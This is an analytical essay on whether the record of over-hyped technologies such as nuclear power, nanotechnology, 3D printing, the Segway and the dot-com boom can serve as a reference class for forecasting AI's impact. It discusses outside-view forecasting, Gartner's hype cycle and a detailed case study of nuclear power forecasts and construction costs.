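# Hyped technologies that fell short as a guide to forecasting AI

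## What is the argument from past hype?

The argument from past hype is a common reason for doubting large claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Promoters of nuclear power, molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom), virtual reality and cryptocurrency all said their technology would change the world, and each technology delivered much less than they promised. Promoters of AI now talk the same way. According to the argument, a sensible forecaster should therefore discount their claims from the outset.

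Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, a remark quoted at the top of the essay *Cutting through the AI hype*. Others fear that AI could lead to human extinction. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the people who argue about such claims into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "sceptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree less about how AI systems work than about how technology has changed societies in the past. Both camps therefore need evidence from the history of earlier technologies.

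Hype here means public claims, attention or investment beyond what the evidence at the time supports. A transformative technology is one that changes how most people live or work, or measurably affects the whole economy.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The argument's logic comes from the psychology of planning. Suppose managers study the plans for a new motorway, including its length, its junctions and the ground it crosses, and estimate that it will cost £100 million. They are taking the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. If they instead asked how the costs of other roads had compared with their budgets, they would be taking the *outside view*, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one form the *reference class*, and the share of those cases in which an outcome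 occurred is that outcome's *base rate*.

Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes how he forecast cost overruns for the UK Department for Transport. The forecaster picks a reference class, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a real comparison, works out the distribution of its outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For roads, the class held 172 finished projects. Four in ten overran their budgets by 10% at most, and eight in ten by 32% at most, so the base rate of larger overruns was one in five. Without knowing any details of the motorway, the forecaster can advise its managers to raise the £100 million budget to £115 million if they accept an even chance of overspending, or to £132 million if they want that chance down to one in five.

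Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why inside-view budgets come out too low. People are optimistic about their own plans, and sponsors who compete for funds understate costs on purpose. The actual costs of past projects are a better guide than the managers' own figure because neither problem affects them. The second reason is relevant to AI too, since many of the people who forecast what AI will do are also raising money to build it.

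In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. He had everyone write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Although Fox already knew this, his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

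Kahneman calls the accuracy of this prediction a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case.

### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Promoters have announced many technologies as transformative.
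2. Most of those technologies fell well short of the announcement.
3. Promoters are announcing AI in the same way.
4. So large claims about AI deserve a low starting probability.

The record of past technologies gives only a starting estimate, which evidence about AI can change. Suppose, for illustration, that one heralded technology in ten has transformed society, so the odds for AI start at 1 to 9. If a forecaster then finds evidence that is five times as likely in a world where AI will transform society as in one where it won't, the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Someone can therefore accept all four steps of the argument and still think a transformation fairly likely, but they can't start from the promoters' own estimate. Flyvbjerg has a similar rule for roads, under which managers may add less to the budget only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly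 better than their colleagues did on past projects.

Step 3 needs a justification. A reference class works when cases that look alike also share the underlying causes of their outcomes. Road projects more or less do, because they run into similar bad ground and similar politics. A chatbot and a virtual reality headset have both had excited press coverage, but it is unclear what other causes of success or failure they share.

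*What's Behind Technological Hype* (Funk, 2019) attributes hype to venture capitalists, consultants, university press offices and technology websites, which all gain when a new technology sounds important. Their numbers have grown, and entrepreneurship programmes alone went from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. If these groups praise every new technology whatever its merits, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about AI from their praise. That is a good reason to ignore the hype, but not to count it against AI or to discount other evidence, such as tests, sales and measured productivity.

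### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Funk applied the argument directly to AI, which he placed in the same speculative bubble as driverless vehicles, robotics and blockchain (the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies). He pointed to nuclear fusion and nanotechnology as earlier disappointments. He also criticized analysts for extrapolating from one or two firms. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, for example, had reasoned from the reported success of DeepMind and Nest Labs, two subsidiaries of Google's parent company, to a 10% cut in energy use in the United Kingdom and other countries. But DeepMind lost about $580 million in 2017, and Nest lost about $569 million in 2018.

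Those accounts are now old, so anyone who follows Funk's remedy for hype in 2026 has to examine customers, costs and suppliers' finances again, which is inside-view work. The revenue comparison in OpenMind's *Blinded by the Hype* is also out of date. E-commerce had reached $446 billion by 2000, in 2020 dollars, whereas around 2020 AI brought in $17 billion, virtual reality $16 billion and blockchain $1.9 billion. The figures showed that AI was then a small business, but they predate ChatGPT and don't show how large it has since become.

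Newer versions of the argument tend to include fewer numbers. *Cutting through the AI hype* lists virtual reality, blockchain, 3D printing and autonomous cars, which "emerged on the other side as modest products, if that". DT Next's *Artificial deja vu*, an opinion piece, relies on a single precedent, blockchain, together with the poor results that the publishers BuzzFeed and CNET got from AI-written content. A single precedent is an analogy and can't supply a base rate, which is a share of a larger set of cases. People still call such analogies "the outside view", a term that has come to cover contrasts other than the original one, according to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*.

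Anecdotes also persuade people more than they should. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes an experiment in which people chose between a treatment and a control that worked half the time. When the treatment worked 90% of the time, 90% of people chose it after a positive anecdote, but only 39% did after a negative one. When it worked 30% of the time, 78% chose it after a positive anecdote and 7% after a negative one. A list of famous flops can sway readers similarly, whatever the true share of hyped technologies that flopped.

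The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a sceptical conclusion through a different argument. Fisher and Severini report that he limited his forecast of AI's economic impact to ten years, predicted a much smaller effect than even many other sceptics did, and warned readers not to believe the "AI hype". Part of his reasoning concerns the technology itself. Where nobody has good information about the right outcome, AI must learn from what people do in similar situations, and he doubts that it will then do better than they do. So "don't believe the hype" can also be the conclusion of an inside-view argument, whose soundness doesn't depend on the record of nanotechnology or virtual reality.

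In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2022) criticizes the habit of relying on the record. He grants that the rule "a new technology won't change everything" is right in the vast majority of cases. But he argues that the rare exceptions are often the cases that matter most, and that an expert who merely repeats the rule could be replaced by an inanimate object with the rule written on it. His argument doesn't refute step 2. It also gives no reason to think that AI is one of the exceptions, which someone would have to show from the details. But it does explain how a forecaster could be right about new technologies year after year and still be useless when a forecast mattered most.

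### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People use the argument to support three conclusions: that AI will have little effect on society, that its effect will come late, and that AI companies are overpriced. They often switch between them without noticing.

Investors can overprice a technology that still goes on to have large effects. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* likens AI to nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when some 1,200 start-ups drew billions in venture capital. The promised revolution didn't arrive and investors lost their enthusiasm, yet semiconductor makers, food producers and medicine all use nanotechnology today. The dot-com boom is a starker case. Funk recalls that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, and the crash did come. But OpenMind's $446 billion figure for e-commerce dates from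 the height of that bubble, and Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States today at around 92%. Investors who thought internet shares too expensive were right, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that the internet itself would not matter.

Some writers hold this mixed position on AI. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* combines warnings of a disastrous bubble in AI stocks with the judgement that machine learning is transforming virtually every industry. Others dispute even the financial comparison. In *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Janků, Reddel and colleagues answer the charge that AI valuations repeat past bubbles by pointing to crucial differences from earlier technology booms. Even if they are right, those differences bear mainly on whether investors will get their money back, and are only weak evidence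 of how much AI will change the world.

A forecast can also be wrong only about timing. In 2018 the BBC published an article titled "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car", which Funk cites as an example of hype about ride-sharing and driverless vehicles. People still buy cars, so the timing was wrong, but the missed date alone doesn't show whether driverless vehicles will eventually displace private ones. Similarly, Acemoglu's forecast of a small effect over ten years is compatible with a large one in the twenty years after that.

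The three are causally linked. For instance, a crash in share prices can reduce research funding and so delay the technology. But a forecaster who wants to rely on such a link has to argue for it, rather than infer it from the share price alone.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, which can have different base rates. This is the *reference class problem*. For example, Flyvbjerg treats guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects. For an even chance of staying within budget, a road project needs 15% more money and a rail project 40% more. A £100 million guided bus scheme therefore needs £115 million or £140 million, depending on its category, though the sponsor should ask for more money in either case.

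For AI, different reference classes give conflicting answers. Few of the technologies that venture capitalists promoted in the 2010s seem to have been transformative. Economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through a whole economy, and large effects are normal in that class, partly because a technology is usually given that label only after it has spread. Prophecies that a new world is about to begin have a dismal record, but the class of great changes in how humans live includes farming and the industrial revolution, which did happen. A slight change in how the class is worded moves the answer from "almost never" to "fairly often", and whoever chooses the wording tends to have a preferred answer. People who argue about forecasting call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis".

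Extrapolating a trend has the same difficulty, because forecasters must still choose which past pattern to extend. Fisher and Severini cite two forecasts that extended different patterns. The American historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a sceptic who models growth with S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%.

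Perhaps some cases fit no class. Before 1903 every attempt at powered, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine had failed, so a forecaster who looked only at earlier attempts would have given the Wright brothers no chance. The same reasoning would rule out the first of anything. The forecaster would also need physics, which is inside-view knowledge, to tell a workable aeroplane from a perpetual motion machine. Forecasting from a class works best when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. This is clearly true of a new motorway. It is much less clear that it is true of AI, and a nuclear reactor, a headset and a digital currency already have little in common.

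Defenders of the outside view can fairly reply that people who expected a technology to change the world have usually had reasons to think their own case was special. Kahneman's team judged its prospects by its own progress, a syllabus outline and a couple of chapters, and calling AI unclassifiable relies on the same kind of reasoning that misled them. Still, Flyvbjerg himself concedes part of the critics' point. He writes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes without any precedent, and that choosing the right class is harder for "new and unfamiliar technologies".

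## What counts as hype, and what counts as underdelivery?

Working out what share of hyped technologies fell short requires deciding which technologies were hyped and what falling short means. Researchers identify hype by what people claimed for a technology, how much attention it got, or how much money went into it. These methods often pick out different technologies.

### Claims, attention and money

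In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as claims that exaggerate a technology's benefits, or the evidence for them, so that others overlook the risks or draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The exaggeration needn't be false. One of her examples is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a stem cell treatment, whose headline said that researchers were "stunned" when it helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had 18 patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects, and tested only whether the treatment was safe. It was adequate for that purpose, but the researchers and the newspaper described it misleadingly.

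Applying this definition means judging what the audience needed to know and how much evidence would have been enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical in plastics, had damaged the eggs of her mice, and she began warning the public although nobody had shown harm in humans. The plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann defines "alarmism" as the inappropriate exaggeration of risks, but she thinks Hunt may not be guilty of it, since weak evidence can justify a warning when babies drink from bottles containing the chemical. In these terms, exaggerated claims about AI are hype when they promise benefits, such as a cure for every disease, and alarmism when they warn of risks, such as AI killing everyone.

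*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) proposes a stricter test for AI, under which any claim about a system's performance or abilities is hype unless reproducible research or rigorous theory supports it. The wording must also be exact, so a developer whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test may not say that the model understands language. The test works for claims about what a system can do now but works badly for forecasts. Long-range predictions can't be tested in advance, so all of them would count as hype, including the correct ones.

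Attention is easier to measure. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reports that researchers looking for hype have mostly counted patents, press coverage and online searches. Anyone can repeat such a count, and every item in it has a date. But a technology may be in the news because it works or because it has just failed. The choice of publications also matters, because early adopters tend to read the technical press and later adopters the mainstream press, so interest in the same technology can peak at two different times.

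Some studies refine the count by comparing how often articles mention a technology's benefits and its risks. Intemann objects that a lopsided count is no sign of hype if the benefits are more likely or larger than the risks. Researchers can also miss hype that works by omission. Press stories about athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma, for example, left out that trials had failed to show a benefit for most sports injuries, though most of the stories didn't claim that science supported the treatment.

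Investment measures how much money people were willing to risk on a technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how hype makes investors afraid of missing out and hurries them into backing companies that have no profits yet. But heavy investment doesn't necessarily mean high expectations, because venture capitalists can fund a company without believing its promises. If a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, expecting 19 to fail and one to return $100 million, it gives each start-up a 5% chance of success and still expects to get back five times its money. Studies of bubbles often use share prices, which have the further limit that they exist only where a technology has listed companies.

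The Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled electric scooter, shows how much measures of hype can differ. In 2001 its inventor made enormous claims for it and the press covered it heavily, but its backers spent only about $100 million developing it. It would be near the top of a list of hyped technologies based on claims or headlines, but might not appear on one based on investment.

### Gartner's hype cycle

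The best-known description of hype is the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. It is a curve with five phases, which Gartner describes roughly as follows. In the "innovation trigger", a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. Early success stories, accompanied by many failures, then raise expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". Interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment" as trials disappoint and some suppliers fail. On the "slope of enlightenment", the surviving suppliers improve their products and more firms learn what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption begins on the "plateau of productivity".

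Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) describes a chart whose vertical axis measures expectations and whose horizontal axis relates them to an innovation's proven value over time. Technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle, though some "fall off along the way". Gartner calls the chart "an objective map", but its disclaimer on the same page says that its publications consist of opinions, "which should not be construed as statements of fact".

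Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the hype cycle curve, after looking at forecasts, press coverage and conversations with clients, and arguing with their colleagues. They draw the curve before they place the technologies on it, so its shape can't come from the data in any single chart.

The meaning of the curve's height is also unclear. Shi and Herniman complain that users of the model sometimes measure expectation and sometimes visibility, which can move in opposite directions. A scandal, for example, makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it. Fenn built the curve by combining a bell curve of early enthusiasm with an S-curve of the technology's performance, so the line tracks people's hopes on the left and increasingly tracks performance on the right.

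The blogger Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, objects most to the curve's recovery. He traces the graph to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful, though he admitted he hadn't quantified this. Fosdick didn't assume that a technology would recover after its peak. In Gartner's version the line always turns up again, which, taken literally as a forecast, means that every hyped technology succeeds. Promoters of blockchain have used it to argue that their slump was a stage on the way to success. Gerard points out that they do so at the bottom of the trough, when they have no evidence that a recovery is coming.

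Technologies also disappear from Gartner's hype cycle chart from one year to the next, and the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been through a peak. Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of the charts and came to believe that the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle. He suspects that people think it does because they remember the technologies that survived. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases, and its results didn't fit Gartner's reports.

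Some technologies rise and fall in this way. Shi and Herniman cite Alkemade and Suurs's study of Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, which analysed several thousand public statements and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels it followed. But for the cycle to be an empirical law, we would have to be able to say in advance which technologies will follow it and how long each phase will last. We would also have to count each technology that never recovers as a failure of either the technology or the law.

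### Promises that help to make themselves true

So far hype has appeared as a mistaken forecast, but sociologists of expectations treat it as one of the causes of what happens next. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that many scientific ventures depend on promises for their momentum, especially before anyone has shown that the product is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), as quoted by Shi and Herniman, describes expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". The word "enactments" matters because people who expect a future start to act on it.

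Suppose engineers announce that cars will soon run on hydrogen. A ministry sets up a research programme, and carmakers join because they don't want their rivals to get ahead. This prompts suppliers to start work on tanks and filling stations, and a committee writes a safety standard. The announcement has made hydrogen cars more likely, even if the engineers had no good grounds for it. The process can also reverse if one disappointing trial leads the ministry to cut funding and the suppliers to leave.

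The hype cycle itself has effects of this kind. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's *After Hype* (2026), describes companies that time their purchases by Gartner's chart and start-ups that tailor their claims to the analysts who compile it. If customers avoid a technology because it is in the trough, they help keep it there.

Promises can bring in money, staff and common standards, which helps greatly when a technology lacks them, but promises can't overcome natural limits. In 2020 several national leaders promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against COVID-19 based on two studies with fewer than forty patients each. Intemann recounts that governments bought up the drug, that patients who needed it for lupus ran short, and that some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Despite this commitment, the drug did not work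 against COVID-19.

This means forecasters can't treat hype and outcome as independent, since hype may slightly raise a technology's chances of success, whatever its merits. The effect also seems to vary between technologies. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on their work to argue that hype recovers more easily from a disappointment when a technology's uses are broad or vague, because its promoters can switch to another use. Promoters of a treatment for a single disease can't do this.

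He takes this furthest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Ordinary hype is short-lived because it suggests that an opportunity is about to close. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time in the future, so nobody can check the promise now, and attention and investment can continue for years. He finds the promise of AGI vague in many ways, with people disagreeing about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it might arrive, what it would be worth, and how it would affect government, the economy, relations between states and human survival.

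This explains well why some claims about AGI are hard to test, but it is a weaker reason to disbelieve them. Belsunces Gonçalves studies statements by AGI's promoters on the assumption that their promises are inflated, so he doesn't test whether they are. Someone in 1750 who correctly predicted that machines would transform human life would have been just as vague about the date and the details. A promise that nobody can check can't be scored as kept or broken, so it shouldn't count toward a base rate. A claim can be scored once its promoter names a date and a measurable result.

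### Four standards of underdelivery

A technology underdelivers when it falls clearly short of a stated promise, either by the promised date or by a later date that the scorer has fixed. The scorer still has to choose which promise to use. People who call a technology a disappointment may mean that it missed the boldest claim made about it, missed a deadline, returned less money than investors put in, or failed to change society. The four technologies below were all heavily promoted in their day, but they do very differently on these standards.

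| Technology | Kept its boldest promise | Met a dated forecast | Repaid investors | Changed society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | No | No | No | No |
| Segway | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud computing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dot-com internet | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Success rate** | **0 of 4** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

Around 2012, 3D printing enthusiasts expected a printer in every home and a new industrial revolution. In 2014 Gartner forecast that manufacturers would ship 2.3 million printers in 2018, but they shipped roughly 600,000. Shares in 3D Systems, a leading manufacturer, lost more than 90% of their value in the two years after January 2014. Factories and dental laboratories use 3D printing routinely, but it has changed most people's lives and jobs very little.

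Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway, said it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. He expected to sell 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. In September 2003 the company recalled every Segway, about 6,000 in all. By most accounts the early backers lost money.

*Cloud computing.* In *The Big Switch* (2008), Nicholas Carr compared companies' own data centres to the private generators that factories gave up once they could buy electricity from the grid. Plenty of companies still run their own data centres. Gartner predicted in 2010 that a fifth of businesses would own no IT assets by 2012, which didn't happen. Yet Amazon's cloud division alone made an operating profit of almost $40 billion in 2024, and much of the world's email, film streaming and office software now runs on rented servers.

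John Perry Barlow declared in 1996 that governments had no sovereignty online, and governments have since shown that they do. In 1999 Intel's chairman, Andy Grove, said that within five years all companies would be internet companies or wouldn't be companies at all. Five years later, online sales were about 2% of American retail. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% from its dot-com peak in March 2000 and took 15 years to recover. The internet nevertheless changed how most people live and work.

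The same four cases can therefore yield a success rate of zero or one half, depending on whether the person scoring them wants to show that hype predicts failure or the opposite. The first column is the least informative, because the more promoters a technology has, the more likely it is that one of them will say something absurd. A very popular technology will therefore nearly always fail this standard. Deadlines are a fairer test, but the result depends on whose forecast the scorer picks, and a cautious forecast might have changed some of the noes to yeses.

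Returns depend on when the investor bought. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index at the start of 1995 was still ahead at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, and scoring returns from the start of 1995 would raise the third column to two out of four. The last column matters most for the question of whether AI will transform society, but it is also the most open to dispute. For example, one could argue that the internet changed society and that cloud computing did not do so in its own right. With only four cases, changing one score moves the success rate by 25 percentage points.

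### Rules for a usable class

To support a forecast, a reference class needs a written promise for each technology. The scorer should choose the source of each promise by a fixed rule, such as taking the most widely quoted forecast of a given year. Otherwise the scorer could pick a wild promise for one technology and a modest one for the next. Each promise also needs a deadline. Where promoters gave none, the scorer should use the same one for all of those technologies, say 20 years after the announcement, and leave out any announced less than 20 years ago.

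Scorers also have to set the outcome measure before they start. "Changed how people travel" is too loose, but two people could look up whether a technology accounts for "a tenth of urban journeys in at least one large country" and agree on the answer.

Finally, whoever decides which technologies were hyped should do so without knowing how they turned out. Many scholars hold that people can tell hype from sound expectations only in hindsight. If they are right, the exercise is circular, because a technology that succeeds stops looking hyped and drops out of the class, leaving only failures. Pollock and Williams disagree, because they think industry analysts can judge which promises are more plausible even though they can't verify them in advance. They concede, however, that nobody has yet shown how far decision-makers work this way. A researcher can partly remove hindsight by giving one person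 only documents from the time, with the names removed, to judge whether the claims went beyond the evidence, and having a second person record the outcomes separately. Even that would probably fail with the internet or the Segway, since anyone would recognise them from a paragraph, so the less famous technologies are the more trustworthy part of such a class.

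## Did nuclear power fail to keep its promise?

Government agencies published dated, numerical forecasts for nuclear power, which are easier to score than the predictions made for most hyped technologies. But people who cite nuclear power as a warning about AI usually quote Lewis Strauss's vaguer 1954 prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter". Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme and was also responsible for developing civilian reactors.

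### What Strauss said

Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* dates the speech to 16 September 1954, when Strauss addressed the National Association of Science Writers in New York on its twentieth anniversary. Without setting a deadline, he said it was "not too much to expect" that his listeners' children would have such electricity in their homes, know of great famines only from history, travel quickly and safely by sea and air, and live far longer.

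A utility that stops metering electricity can still charge each household a flat fee, which makes sense when an extra unit costs less to supply than to measure and bill. Strauss probably meant something like this, because a few days later he compared the electricity of the future to water, which he said was already too cheap to meter.

Strauss didn't name the source of the electricity in his prediction. Some defenders of the industry say he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones. All commercial nuclear plants use fission. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, argued that Strauss was championing a secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood, and couldn't mention it in public. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, another trade body, also said in 2003 that Strauss meant fusion, and complained that the quotation had plagued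 the industry since its early days.

Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence in Strauss's papers that the speech was about fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech covered topics such as reactors and medical isotopes. Days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction, said the day might be "close at hand" and hoped to live to see it. This answer makes it hard to believe that he had meant fusion in the speech. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

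However, Strauss was speaking for himself, not the AEC. He told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he personally felt free to.

### What engineers and utilities expected

Many people who knew the economics of electricity disagreed with him. C. G. Suits, director of research at General Electric, had already warned in 1951 that atomic energy would be "expensive power, not cheap power". Makhijani (2004), who quotes Suits, explains that even free fuel wouldn't have made electricity too cheap to meter, because most of the cost is in the generating equipment and the network that delivers the power. Free fuel would have cut bills for households and small businesses by only 15%.

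Utilities made the same objection at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" and said utilities would welcome many more customers, each with a meter. The NRC also quotes James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, who said nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. But William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, featured the phrase prominently in his articles and a book.

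Makhijani goes further and accuses the government of spreading propaganda that it knew to be false. He says that none of the official and corporate cost studies done by 1954 had found that nuclear power would be cheap. Gielecki and Hewlett's 1994 review for the US Energy Information Administration, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, reports, however, that people had expected nuclear plants to compete with coal and oil since the first studies of the late 1940s and early 1950s. It is therefore fairer to test the industry's promises by whether nuclear electricity became competitive than by whether it became too cheap to meter.

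### The forecasts and the reactors

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large reactor. The AEC's 1974 forecast was 850 to 1,400 GW. In 1975 its successor agency cut the low figure to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The country had 98 GW in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, less than an eighth of the AEC's lowest forecast.

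World forecasts were no better. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, with nuclear stations generating more than half of the world's electricity. At the end of 2025 the world had 368.6 GW in operation, about a tenth of the forecast for 2000, according to the industry report summarised by Hangül (2026) in *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*.

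The forecasters had some grounds for optimism. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that a nuclear plant's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three to four years. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 207 American reactors in operation, under construction or on order, with a total capacity of 197.5 GW. But utilities cancelled many of those orders, and by 1994 they had completed no reactor ordered after 1973.

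Part of the error came from overestimating growth in electricity demand. Forecasters expected demand to keep growing by 7–8% a year, but American demand grew by only 2.9% a year between 1974 and 1993. Over 26 years, demand grows 6.6-fold at 7.5% a year but only 2.1-fold at 2.9%. If the AEC had kept nuclear power's share of supply the same but used the lower growth rate, its low forecast of 850 GW would have fallen to about 270 GW. That is still almost three times the country's nuclear capacity in 2000, so slow demand growth explains a large part of the shortfall but not all of it.

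Whether nuclear power fell short also depends on the year of the forecast. In 1962 American forecasters expected 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980. They raised this to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, then cut it to 102 GW in 1974. Resources' *Atomic power plants* noted while the forecasts were rising that the top of one official range tended to become the bottom of the next. The United States had about 52 GW in 1980, so the 1962 forecast was too low, and those made at the height of the boom were two or three times the actual capacity.

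Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996. It was 9% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. The share fell because other sources grew faster. Nuclear output reached a record in 2025, but according to Forbes BiH's *Kina podigla globalnu proizvodnju nuklearne energije na rekordni nivo*, that record was only about 1.5% above 2006 output, and output would have fallen in 2025 without China.

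### Why reactors cost so much

The Energy Information Administration compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 American plants. The figures below, which Gielecki and Hewlett reproduce, are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night.

| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost as a multiple of estimate |
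|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities raised their estimates as the overruns mounted, but costs rose faster. Even taking the outside view, by adjusting estimates for overruns at earlier plants, would not have been enough. If a utility in 1976 had noticed that plants begun ten years earlier cost twice their estimates, and had doubled its own budget of $794 per kilowatt, the average final cost for that period would still have exceeded the doubled budget by about a third.

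The boom began with misleading prices. Westinghouse and General Electric agreed to sell several early plants at fixed prices, and bore substantial unexpected costs when they built them. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and moved to much larger designs before anyone had much experience with small ones. Larger size tended to reduce the cost per kilowatt, but the larger plants took so much longer to build that the cost of the delays outweighed the savings. Most American reactors were also custom designs, so builders could rarely apply what they learned on one site to the next.

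The NRC tightened its safety rules while plants were under construction, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities had to change designs, replace equipment and hire many more people. The average plant employed 150 people in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. By 1992 a nuclear plant cost about as much to run as a fossil-fuel plant, even before construction costs. But Three Mile Island can't fully explain the overruns, because plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice their estimates, and utilities had finished most of them before the accident.

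Interest made slow construction even more expensive. If a utility spends $1 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8%, it owes about $1.22 billion when the plant opens. If the same work takes ten years, the utility owes about $1.51 billion. It earns nothing from the plant until the plant opens.

France avoided some of these problems because a single state-owned utility built a few standard designs in series under stable rules. Yet Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, reconstructed costs from the utility's investment accounts and estimated that the cost per kilowatt roughly tripled, after inflation, between the first reactors and the last. Official figures published by the French national audit office in 2012 showed a smaller increase, from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim in the 1970s to €2,060 at Chooz around 2000, in 2010 prices. Both sets of figures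 show costs rising despite unusually good conditions for cutting them. More recent French projects have gone worse. The Flamanville-3 reactor joined the grid 18 years after construction began, and the expected cost of six planned reactors is already 41% above the 2021 estimate, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire* (2026).

South Korea may be an exception. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that South Korea's overnight costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. The country repeated its designs, often building reactors in pairs. Critics, including Grubler and the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey, replied that overnight costs leave out interest and so hide the cost of delays, and that outsiders couldn't verify the Korean figures. The first objection matters less for South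 Korea than for the United States, because Korean builders usually finished a reactor in five or six years. The second is harder to answer. If the figures are roughly right, rising costs are a common result of how countries have built reactors rather than an unavoidable feature of the technology.

### How the case scores

By the four standards of underdelivery, nuclear power clearly broke its boldest promise, which was to make electricity too cheap to meter. It also missed the AEC's forecasts for 2000 by a wide margin, although it would count as a success if judged by the 1962 forecast for 1980.

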